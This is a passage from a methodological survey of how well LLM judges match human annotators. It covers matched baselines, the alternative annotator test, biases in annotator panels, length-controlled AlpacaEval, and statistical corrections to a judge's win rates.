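In the first row, a judge only slightly better than a coin toss can match the human figure. Formal tests have the same weakness when human agreement is very low. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass their replacement test once alpha between people fell below 0.1.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* makes the mismatched comparison. Its judge agreed with the human majority on which of two arguments was more persuasive 72% of the time, and the researchers compared this with 56% agreement between pairs of people. But on average, about 65% of the people who judged a pair of arguments voted with the majority, and using that figure reduces the judge's lead from 16 points to 7. As in the MT-Bench study, each person's own vote counts toward the majority, which raises the human figure, so a fair comparison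 would probably put the lead between 7 and 16 points.

### The matched baseline

A matched baseline removes the judge's advantage by measuring people against the same kind of target. Researchers hold out each person in turn, combine the others' verdicts, and measure the held-out person's agreement with the result. They then compare the average of these agreement rates with the judge's. AlpacaFarm compared its judge with a fourth worker in this way. MT-Bench's figures of 85% and 81% avoid the problem differently, because both come from single votes.

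Panel size affects agreement rates. If researchers hold out one of the three people in the worked example and settle disagreements between the other two by coin toss, the pair's verdict is right only 75% of the time, no more often than one person's. The held-out person agrees with that verdict 62.5% of the time, while a judge scored against all three people gets 67.2%. Researchers can make the panels the same size by recruiting a fourth annotator or by scoring the judge against the same two people.

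He and colleagues applied a matched baseline to three published software-engineering benchmarks, none of which contain chat responses. People had rated 1,163 code summaries, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on code changes) and 124 code snippets on five-point scales, with three ratings per summary, six per commit message and nine per snippet. The original studies had scored their judges against a combined human rating. For each benchmark, He and colleagues took the judge that the original study reported as best and compared it with held-out people, using the median as the combined rating.

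The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for five of the nine comparisons.

| What people rated | Between people | Held-out person and the rest | Judge and combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
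| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the last two rows, the judge seems to do better than people when compared with the first column of figures, but it does worse than the held-out person. The judge was below the matched baseline in all nine comparisons. The gaps in the last two rows were not statistically significant, so the evidence that people did better is strong for the code summaries and for what changed in a commit, and weaker for the rest.

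### Items on which people disagree

*Beyond correlation* (2024) recommended reporting a judge's agreement separately for items with more and less human consensus. This can reveal weaknesses that don't show in an overall figure, but it can also make a judge look better than people on the most disputed items.

People's ratings of how well a commit message explained the reason for a change differed by at least two points on half of the messages. On these messages, GPT-4's alpha with the median rating was 0.63, compared with 0.40 between people. The held-out person reached 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 could be chance. When He and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual raters instead of the median, it still had a small lead of 0.07.

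He and colleagues held out one human rater of code summaries, picked the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed, and scored the held-out rater as if that person were the judge. The held-out rater beat the baseline by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo still did better than the held-out rater on the most disputed summaries, where all three ratings of the content differed. Its alpha with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out rater's was close to zero.

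The way researchers select items can therefore create the lead. If they choose summaries because two people disagreed about them, those two people necessarily agree poorly on that set, but a third rater, human or model, is not restricted in this way. A chat study would have the same problem if it selected the prompts on which its annotators split and then reported that GPT-4 sided with the majority more often than they did.

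He and colleagues also tried three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the combined ratings more closely than the original judge did in four of the nine comparisons, and the other two models did so in two each. A stronger model did not reliably bring the verdicts closer to people's, though all three used the prompts that had worked best for the older judges, which may have held them back.

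These results show how much the choice of baseline can matter, but not how well GPT-4 would judge chat responses. Rating a commit message requires understanding a code change, and the annotators used a scale instead of choosing between two responses.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned the held-out comparison into a pass-or-fail test with five steps:

1. At least three people and the model judge the same items, usually 50 to 100. With only two people, there would be no group verdict, and the result would depend heavily on one person's habits.
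2. Researchers hold out one person. For each item, they calculate what share of the remaining people gave the same verdict as the model, and what share gave the same verdict as the held-out person.
3. The model earns a point if its share is at least as high as the person's. The person earns a point if their share is at least as high as the model's. When the shares are equal, both earn a point.
4. Researchers average the points over all items and subtract an allowance for the model's lower cost from the person's average. A paired t-test then checks whether the model's average is significantly higher than what remains.
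5. They repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people, which means two out of three.

The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. This choice can determine whether the model passes. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the model matches the remaining people better than the held-out person does on 15, the person matches them better on 20, and the two are equal on 65. With ties counted for both, the model's average is 0.80 and the person's is 0.85. If the counts were the same for all three annotators, the model would pass with an allowance of 0.2 and fail with 0.15 or 0.1.

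The same verdicts could therefore justify replacing experts but not crowd workers. Calderon and colleagues defend the larger allowance for experts because experts cost more and are more reliable. They found that almost every model they tested passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05. A pass may therefore depend on the allowance, which a paper omits if it reports only the pass.

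All six models that Calderon and colleagues tested on MT-Bench failed, even with the allowance for experts. GPT-4o came closest, matching the remaining annotators at least as well as the held-out person did on 77% of items. As in any non-inferiority test, failing does not show that a model is worse than a person. The MT-Bench data also suited the test poorly. They covered 120 items and three annotators, but only about two annotators judged each item, so holding one out usually left just one for comparison.

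A model can also pass without telling good answers from bad ones. In SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model that also gave the top score most of the time, passed the test for this quality, while stronger models that used the whole scale scored much lower. A chat study that compares a strong system with a weak one has the same kind of imbalance, and a judge that always chose the strong system might pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest correcting for this by giving more weight to items with rarer verdicts.

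### When the three annotators resemble each other

Passing the test gives researchers a reason to use the model instead of another annotator like those on the panel, for similar items and with the same instructions. It does not show that the panel was right. Calderon and colleagues proved that, when annotators choose among fixed options, a judge that always gives the panel's majority verdict gets a perfect score. A judge therefore scores well by reproducing the panel's opinions, including its mistakes.

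This matters most when the annotators are alike. Suppose three graduate students from the same department all prefer detailed answers, and often choose a long response with a factual error over a short correct one. They agree with each other, so the study appears reliable. But a judge that also favors detail will match their choices more often than one that penalizes the errors. Researchers would need annotators with different habits or a separate fact check to discover the problem.

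Omar and colleagues simulated a more mixed panel, with a larger and a smaller group that disagreed about the right answers. A model that followed the larger group usually passed the test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend running the test separately within each group if researchers want the model to represent both.

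Two real panels can differ even more than this. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, which had been rated by three experts and five crowd workers. The same model judge's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd workers'. Careless individual crowd workers can't fully explain this, because each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts' average predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the judge did.

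The crowd workers' ratings depended partly on which article a summary described but hardly at all on which system had written it, so they would have been almost useless for ranking the systems, even though the workers agreed with one another. Narayanan could not identify the cause. The panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, because the experts rated the summaries twice and could see each other's first scores before the second round. Without the expert panel, a researcher would have had a consistent human baseline and no indication of the problem.

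### The case for accepting the judge

The usual alternative to a model judge is to hire more people like those already on the panel, who also make mistakes. If the model agrees with the panel as well as another person would, using it in that person's place loses little and saves money. This is a good argument for using the model as an annotator, even if the panel's agreement is too low to prove that the model or the people are accurate.

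There is some evidence that models that pass such tests are also accurate. One dataset in the study by Omar and colleagues consists of small photographs with known correct labels, and individual people identified the photographs correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Chat preferences have no known correct answers, but the result shows that the test can separate better from worse judges when people are mostly right.

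The worked example may also underrate the judge, because it assumes that one response is always better. If people instead all agree on a quarter of the pairs and split evenly on the rest as a matter of taste, two people again agree 62.5% of the time. But no judge can then agree with a randomly chosen person more often than that, because either verdict on an evenly split pair matches only half of the people. In this case, a judge that matches human–human agreement has done as well as possible.

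These explanations cannot be told apart from the 62.5% alone, but they can be with more votes per pair. If ten people judged each pair, most pairs would have a clear majority for one response in the original example and a roughly even split in the second. Real disagreements probably come from both mistakes and differences in taste, so studies with one or two votes per pair leave it unclear how much better a judge could be.

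The realistic alternative to a model is often a crowd worker, and the model may be the better choice. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took texts from 14 published political-science papers and gave the same yes-or-no coding rules to 13 models, 165 crowd workers and three doctoral students. The models agreed with the students more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 papers. The average alpha was 0.33 for models and 0.20 for crowd workers, with a 95% interval for the gap of 0.03 to 0.23. The comparison was like for like because the researchers scored individual models and individual workers against individual students.

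The comparison used only 20 texts per paper, and the researchers chose half of them because the models disagreed about them. The students also wrote the paper, and they had used GPT-5.5 to help write the coding rules, which may have made the rules easier for models to follow. The three students share a field and a university, so agreement with them is open to the same objection as agreement with any panel of similar people. The tasks were classifications, such as whether a text discussed taxes, so the results do not show that models are better than crowd workers at choosing between chat responses, but they make it harder to assume that any human verdict is better than a model's.

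Nakamura and colleagues also found that human–human agreement can be low because the instructions are unclear. For one paper, they rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. The alpha between the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several newer models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer rules. Chat studies often ask only which response is better or more appropriate, so some of the disagreement among their annotators may come from the vagueness of the question. A clearer question would raise the human–human agreement that the judge has to match.

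## Who the annotators are

The annotators in the six studies were mostly students or crowd workers, and in four studies the authors also judged some responses. Such panels can be good at spotting errors, but they provide weak evidence about what the public prefers.

Researchers still often recruit colleagues as annotators or do the work themselves. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), a method for testing judges of customer-service agents, used two employees and four interns from the authors' company. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of errors in emotion labels, used six colleagues, all male student researchers aged 20 to 28. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chat model's advice changes with the user's name, and four of its authors and one outsider checked its model judges.

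| Study | Who judged | Connection to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 58 people, mostly graduate students | Authors also voted, with separate results |
| LIMA | Crowd workers and authors | Screened the crowd workers by agreement |
| DPO | 25 student and ex-student volunteers | Same university |
| AlpacaFarm | 16 crowd workers | Selected for agreeing with the authors |
| QLoRA | Crowd workers | Authors also compared some responses |
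| KTO | Workers at an outside service | None reported |
| Casu and colleagues | Six colleagues, one later dropped | Colleagues |
| Chochlakis and colleagues | Six male student researchers | Colleagues |
| Abeliuk and colleagues | Five people | Four were authors |
| Chang and colleagues | Two employees, four interns | Same company |

### How a panel can bias the results

A close connection to the authors can cause several different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

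| Problem | Effect on the win rate | Effect on agreement with the judge | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared background | Towards whatever the group likes | Higher if the judge has similar tastes, otherwise lower | Outside raters, results for each annotator |
| Knowing the hypothesis | Usually towards the new system | Lower, unless the judge also favours that system | Raters who don't know the study's purpose |
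| Recognising one's own system | Usually towards that system | Same as above | Outside raters, removing stylistic clues |
| Selection for agreeing with the authors | Towards the authors' tastes | Higher if the judge resembles the authors | Neutral screening, exclusion rules set in advance |

Annotators' shared background can move a win rate in either direction. A panel that likes detail will favour whichever system writes more, even if a competitor built it. Neither hiding the systems' names nor preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, helps with this. The panel has to include people with other backgrounds, and the researchers have to report each group's results separately, because an average can hide a consistent difference between groups.

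Annotators who know the hypothesis may favor the new system in close cases, which can change its win rate substantially but their agreement with the judge only slightly. Suppose that, without this bias, an annotator would prefer each system in 50 of 100 comparisons and agree with the judge on 70. If the annotator switches ten verdicts to the new system, its win rate rises from 50% to 60%. If the judge agreed with seven of the ten original verdicts, it agrees with three of the switched ones, so overall agreement falls from 70% to 66%.

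Medical trials measure this kind of bias better than chat studies do. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of studies that compared trials with and without blinding, found almost no effect when it combined objective and subjective outcomes. But for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated its benefit. Odds ratios in the unblinded trials were 0.64 times those in the blinded trials (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). A bias of that size would raise the win rate of one of two equally good chat systems from 50% to 61% (interval 51% to 70%). *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, rated the evidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits as moderately certain. Annotators in most chat studies do not see the systems' names, so 61% is closer to a worst case than a typical result.

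Researchers can easily keep annotators unaware of a study's purpose if they hire outsiders. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of how prompts affect test scores, hired three undergraduates with no previous involvement and did not tell them the paper's topic. All three attended the same university, so they may have had similar backgrounds. Each made 3,600 judgments in about six hours, or about one every six seconds. That pace is plausible for checking an answer against a known solution, but far too fast for comparing two chat responses.

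Hiding system names is less effective if annotators can recognise a system by its style, as the LIMA authors might have. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) found it "relatively straightforward" for software to identify which model wrote a text, but people may do worse. Researchers could measure this by asking annotators, after they vote, to guess which system wrote each response. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

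Removing stylistic clues can also change what people are judging. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), which studied language models as reviewers of scientific papers, three co-authors and ten other people compared 15 pairs of papers, one written by humans and one by a model in each pair. To hide the source, the researchers removed the figures, appendices and references. They acknowledged that this may have made some papers, especially those written by humans, seem less complete. The annotators' kappa was about 0.52.

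Selecting workers who agree with the authors makes a panel of outsiders more likely to share the authors' tastes. AlpacaFarm's test used only 25 comparisons with a 70% threshold, so someone whose true agreement was 66% would still pass about one time in three, and someone at 75% would fail about one time in four. The test therefore selected only loosely for the authors' tastes and probably raised the agreement scores less than a longer test would have.

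AlpacaFarm later removed a worker who often disagreed with GPT-4, which affected agreement with the judge more directly. If 16 workers judged equal numbers of comparisons, and 15 of them agreed with GPT-4 66% of the time and one agreed 50% of the time, removing that one would raise the average from 65% to 66%. The effect is small, but it would be larger in a panel of five or six. Researchers can instead screen workers on questions with a correct answer, set the exclusion rule in advance, and report the results with and without the excluded workers.

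### Panels of colleagues and authors

The company panel shows that coworkers do not necessarily agree. Chang and colleagues split their six annotators into two groups of three, and each group judged 75 pairs of agent transcripts. For each pair, the annotators picked the transcript that was better on one criterion, such as friendliness. Two annotators in the same group agreed on 68% of the pairs of transcripts on average, with a kappa of 0.35. Agreement ranged from 65% to 81% in one group and from 56% to 67% in the other. Even when both annotators said they were certain, they agreed only 68% to 85% of the time.

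The six annotators were software engineers and computer scientists with experience of language model agents, and customers might judge friendliness differently. None was an author, and the researchers hid which transcript in each pair was meant to be better. Both precautions reduce the risk of favouritism. The annotators worked in two groups of three, and each group judged 75 pairs. All three annotators agreed on 59% of pairs in one group and 44% in the other. This gap is 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, or to the groups judging different transcripts. Reporting only the more consistent group would have made people look considerably more reliable.

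Chochlakis and colleagues wrote that they asked six coworkers "to get as many perspectives as possible". All six were men in their twenties. They compared emotion labels for short texts and preferred GPT-4's corrections to the original labels (p < 0.001). That p-value accounts for chance variation between judgments but not for the choice of annotators, so the result does not show how women or older people would read the same texts. The paper does describe the panel, so readers can take this limitation into account.

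Abeliuk and colleagues tested whether authors agree with each other more than with an outsider. They collected three ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for each of 198 responses and calculated the Spearman correlation for every pair of annotators.

| Quality rated | Average for pairs of authors | Average for pairs with the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| How technical the response was | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| How helpful it was | 0.12 | 0.19 |

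The authors agreed slightly less with each other than with the outsider, and the researchers found no evidence that the authors' involvement had inflated agreement. However, each pair of annotators shared only about 60 responses, so the difference of 0.07 has a standard error of at least 0.08, and the results are compatible with the authors agreeing somewhat more with each other. A different outsider might have given another result, and the correlations were so low that there was little agreement to inflate. All the responses came from an OpenAI model, so the authors had no system of their own to favour, and the check cannot rule out that bias in other studies.

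MT-Bench provides some evidence in the other direction, because its authors agreed with GPT-4 more often than the other annotators did. The gap was 7 points on the first turn with draws excluded, which is about three standard errors if the votes are independent.

### What crowd workers, experts and GPT-4 overlook

Because preferences have no correct answers to check against, researchers can plant errors and see who penalises them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions contained factual errors, some imitated a learner's English, and each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. The researchers edited any answer that lacked its intended flaw.

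The crowd panel of 377 Mechanical Turk workers in the US judged 5,280 comparisons. Twenty experts judged 200 of these. They were experts only in a loose sense, since they just needed a master's degree from an English-speaking country, which makes them similar to MT-Bench's graduate students. GPT-4 and Claude judged all the comparisons. The table shows some of the resulting Elo ratings. Answers are the long version unless marked otherwise.

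| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

Crowd workers mostly overlooked factual errors, even absurd ones such as one answer's advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. By the Elo formula, a correct answer would score 59% against one with several major errors if crowd workers judged, 83% if experts did, and 97% if GPT-4 did, counting a draw as half a win. Crowd workers also rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones.

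The experts caught major errors but rated responses only slightly lower for one minor error or for bad spelling. These Elo ratings may understate the strength of the experts' preferences, because each version started at 1000 and its rating moved gradually over only about 33 expert comparisons.

GPT-4 was more sensitive to errors, but the way it weighted them was questionable. It rated answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, and correct answers with bad grammar below fluent answers with major errors. It sometimes rated a longer answer higher even when its explanation mentioned the errors. The prompt's instruction to consider the level of detail may have contributed to this.

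Asking separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language improved GPT-4's judgments. On accuracy, it rated short correct answers (1158) well above answers with several minor errors (993). The same change did not help the crowd workers, who rated short correct answers 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors 955.

Neither crowd workers (kappa 0.11) nor experts (kappa 0.09) agreed much with GPT-4 on single comparisons. Yet the crowd workers' ratings put the 12 versions in nearly the same order as GPT-4's, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the experts. The crowd workers had barely penalised major errors, which the correlations alone do not show. QLoRA's human ratings may have the same weakness, because its crowd workers judged responses to the 80 questions from which Wu and Aji took their 40.

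### How preferences vary between groups of people

Age has the clearest measured effect. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, who each talked to two unnamed models at once and then chose between them. The researchers work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants. They ranked 28 models within each group and overall. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

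People aged 18 to 34 ranked Mistral's Magistral Medium first in the US and second in the UK, while those aged 55 and over ranked it fifth and tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall and did better with older people. A panel of students could therefore pick a different winner than a panel of retired people. The shifts in rank may exaggerate the differences, because many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. Older people also declared slightly more draws (12.5%) than the youngest group (9.7%).

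*HumT DumT* (2025) found that people generally preferred responses with a less human-like tone, with no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. The groups may still have differed, and the result covers only one aspect of style.

Evidence on nationality is less direct. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, so adding one person from each country would not make a small panel representative.

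The same study found that English responses from 21 models nearly all expressed secular values and individual self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. As a result, ordinary chat comparisons may show less disagreement than they otherwise would. If both responses express the same values, people who would prefer different values cannot show it, and may agree on which response is better written.

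When a task requires expertise, experts can agree with each other much more than lay people do. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts and a larger group of lay people rated emotional-support replies on three qualities. The experts' kappas with each other were 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40, while agreement between lay people, on a similar measure, was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. The average lay rating still agreed moderately with the average expert rating (0.41 to 0.53), so much of the lay disagreement was probably random. Two model judges' agreement with the average expert rating was 0.63 to 0.72.

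*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found a larger gap for written summaries. On factual consistency, the alpha between experts and the median crowd rating was −0.35, compared with 0.65 between experts and Gemma 3, a Google model. The exception was fluency, where both the crowd and the model had a negative alpha with the experts.

### When a research-team panel is good enough

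Researchers have good reasons to use themselves or their colleagues as annotators. These annotators understand the instructions, have an interest in doing the work carefully, and may know the subject. They can judge code or technical explanations that the KTO workers had to skip. They are easy to recruit, although not always cheap. The company panel received $300 for 450 judgments, or about 67 cents each, while AlpacaFarm's crowd workers cost about 30 cents per comparison, although the panel's transcripts were probably more work to read than a pair of chat responses.

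These advantages help most with questions that have a checkable answer, such as whether a response contains a factual error, whether code runs, or whether a summary contradicts its source. When an author marks an error, somebody else can confirm it. Blinding is still necessary, because an author who knows which responses are a competitor's could search them more thoroughly for errors.

A research team is much less suitable for finding out what users at large prefer. Even a careful 25-year-old computer scientist cannot know which response a 60-year-old would choose, and nobody can check a stated preference against a source. The DPO volunteers' judgments, for example, can support a claim about how people like them judge summaries, but extending that claim to the public would require a broader sample.

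Such a sample does not have to be expensive. Petrova and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour for a task that typically took 15 minutes, or about £2.25 per person. At that rate, a hundred strangers making one comparison each would cost about £225 before platform fees.

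## From agreement on single responses to benchmark scores

Most of the human studies measured how often a judge and people agree on single comparisons, but benchmark scores are win rates. High agreement limits how far the judge's win rate can be from the human one, but only loosely. The difference depends more on which model the judge's errors favor than on how many errors it makes.

### How far off a win rate can be

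If draws are excluded, the judge's win rate for a system can differ from the human win rate by at most one minus the agreement. As in the McNemar test, b stands for the comparisons in which people prefer the system and the judge prefers its opponent, and c for the reverse, but here both are shares of the total. Agreement is then 1 − (b + c), and the judge's win rate minus the human one is c − b, which cannot be larger than b + c in either direction. With 80% agreement and a human win rate of 60%, the judge's win rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

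The judge reaches these extremes only if all its errors favour the same side. The table shows two less extreme cases, both with 80% agreement and a win rate of 60% according to the human annotators.

| | Errors equally likely in both directions | Errors favouring the system |
|---|---|---|
| Judge is right when the system should win | 80% | 90% |
| Judge is right when the system should lose | 80% | 65% |
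| Agreement | 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 80% | 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 80% |
| Judge's win rate | 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 56% | 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 68% |

The two judges make the same number of errors, but the win rates they give the system are 12 points apart. Even the first judge's win rate is 4 points too low, because the system wins more often than it loses, so the judge mistakes more wins for losses than losses for wins. Errors of this kind pull win rates towards 50%.

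That pull has little effect on a ranking. If the first judge has the same error rates for every system, a 10-point gap between two systems shrinks to 6 points, but the same system stays ahead. The ranking can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose people give two systems the same 60% win rate against a baseline, and the judge has the error rates in the first column for one system and those in the second column for the other. The second system then leads by 12 points in the judge's results, although people see no difference. Checking agreement would not reveal the problem, because it is 80% for both systems.

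In the DPO study, GPT-4 and the volunteers agreed on 79% of the SFT comparisons, so their win rates could have differed by up to 21 points. The actual gap was 11 points, because 20 of the 26 disagreements went against SFT.

In the LIMA study, GPT-4's margins were larger than people's. Noise in the human votes could explain this, because it pulls the human win rates towards 50%. Random errors by GPT-4 would shrink its own margins in the same way, so they cannot explain the difference.

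### Moderate agreement and the same ranking

In 2023, Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?* compared GPT-4 with professional annotators from the data company Scale AI. Four open models with 12 or 13 billion parameters answered 327 prompts, 25 of them about code. The annotators and GPT-4 rated every pair of responses from 1 (the first is much better) to 8 (the second is much better). The table shows the resulting Elo ratings, without draws.

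| Model | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 1140 | 1134 |
| Koala-13B | 1073 | 1082 |
| OpenAssistant-12B | 986 | 972 |
| Dolly-12B | 802 | 812 |

The order is the same, and no rating differs by more than 14 points, well within the human ratings' margins of error of about 75 points. Yet on single comparisons, GPT-4's ratings correlated only moderately with people's: 0.60 for brainstorming, 0.44 for question answering, 0.40 for summaries and 0.33 for code. Hugging Face suggested that people are better at noticing inaccuracies, which matter more in the factual categories.

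Position bias explains some of the disagreement. GPT-4 gave far too many ratings of 1, favouring whichever response came first. The order was random, so the bias lowered the item-level correlation without changing the ranking much. When the researchers warned GPT-4 about the bias, it favoured the second response instead. Koala then scored higher than Vicuna, 1105 to 1066, although Vicuna stayed ahead when the ratings included draws.

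Random ordering cannot remove the effect of a preference for a style that some systems use more than others. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge answers written by skilled people, which received a rating of 940, below three of the four models. One prompt asked for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*, and the human answer was just "Fiction". GPT-4 strongly preferred Koala's paragraph, calling it more detailed and accurate, although Koala had described the novel's heroine as a man.

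Hugging Face suspected that GPT-4 favours models trained on the output of other language models, and also found it biased against concise, correct answers. But the comparison includes no human ratings of the human-written answers. People, too, might have preferred a longer reply over a one-word answer, so GPT-4's low rating is not necessarily an error.

### How AlpacaEval adjusts for length

Length is the best-studied example of an error that favours some systems. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to remove it from AlpacaEval's win rates. In the version they adjusted, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. It compares each model's responses to 805 instructions with its own, and gives a probability that the model's response is better. The adjustment has four steps:

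1. For every instruction, record the judge's probability and the difference in length between the two responses.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction.
3. Set the length term to zero and leave the other two unchanged, which predicts what the judge would have preferred if both responses had been equally long.
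4. Average these predictions over the 805 instructions.

In simplified notation, the regression is

P(model preferred) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + ψ · difficulty).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts only a little more than a large one. The researchers estimated the difficulty of each instruction once, using data from all the models together. They fitted θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the other models' scores.

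For example, suppose θ and the difficulty term add up to −0.4 for some instruction, φ is 0.8, and the response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, and the predicted preference is logistic(0.21), or 55%. Without the length term, the prediction is logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard responses ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The adjustment narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%. It also raised the win rate of an older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places on the leaderboard. A Mistral model trained with KTO, which wrote long answers, fell from 33.2% to 29.7% and dropped eight places.

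Developers can still influence the adjusted score. The researchers cut most of a GPT-4 model's responses to a few characters and left intact only those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the bad results to length, and the adjusted win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting the size of φ reduced this to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the length a model was told to aim for shifted its adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

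### What the correlation with Chatbot Arena shows

The adjustment raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is good evidence that the adjusted scores put a wide range of models in roughly the same order as Arena's voters do. The evidence that the adjustment improved the ranking is weaker, since the increase has a p-value of 0.07. As with AlpacaFarm's 0.98, the high correlation doesn't show whether the win rates are accurate or whether neighbouring models are in the right order. Arena's voters may also like long answers, and Dubois and colleagues call the votes only a "silver standard".

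The regression uses no human verdicts. It estimates how strongly GPT-4 Turbo's preferences depend on length and removes all of that dependence, including any part that people share. Crowd workers shared some of it in the original AlpacaEval data, where always choosing the longer response matched their majority 62% of the time. The adjusted win rate therefore estimates what the judge would prefer at equal length, which may differ from what people prefer. Only human verdicts can show how much of the judge's preference for length is an error.

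### Correcting a judge with human labels

Researchers usually collect human verdicts, report the agreement, and then publish the judge's win rate unchanged. The same verdicts could be used to correct it. Suppose a judge decides 2,000 comparisons and gives a system a 68% win rate. People then label 200 of these comparisons, chosen at random:

| | Judge: system | Judge: opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
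| People: system | 110 | 12 | 122 |
| People: opponent | 28 | 50 | 78 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

The judge agrees with people on 160 of the 200, or 80%, but most of its errors favour the system. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

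The judge agrees with people in 110 of the 122 comparisons where they prefer the system (a sensitivity of 90.2%) and in 50 of the 78 where they prefer the opponent (a specificity of 64.1%). The corrected rate is (0.680 + 0.641 − 1)/(0.902 + 0.641 − 1), or about 59%.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that measures the judge's bias on the labelled comparisons and subtracts it from the judge's overall rate:

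corrected rate = judge's rate on everything + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled comparisons).

In the example, this gives 68 + (61 − 69), or 60%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adds only part of what the judge contributes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on everything − judge's rate on the labelled comparisons).

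The best value of the weight λ is the one that makes the estimate most precise. A λ of 1 gives the simpler formula, and a λ of 0 leaves out the judge. Here the best value is about 0.6, so the estimate is 61 + 0.6 × (68 − 69), or 60.4%.

| Method | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 comparisons | 68% | 1.0 points |
| People alone, 200 comparisons | 61% | 3.4 points |
| Misclassification formula | 59% | 5.4 points |
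| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 3.1 points |
| PPI++ | 60.4% | 2.9 points |

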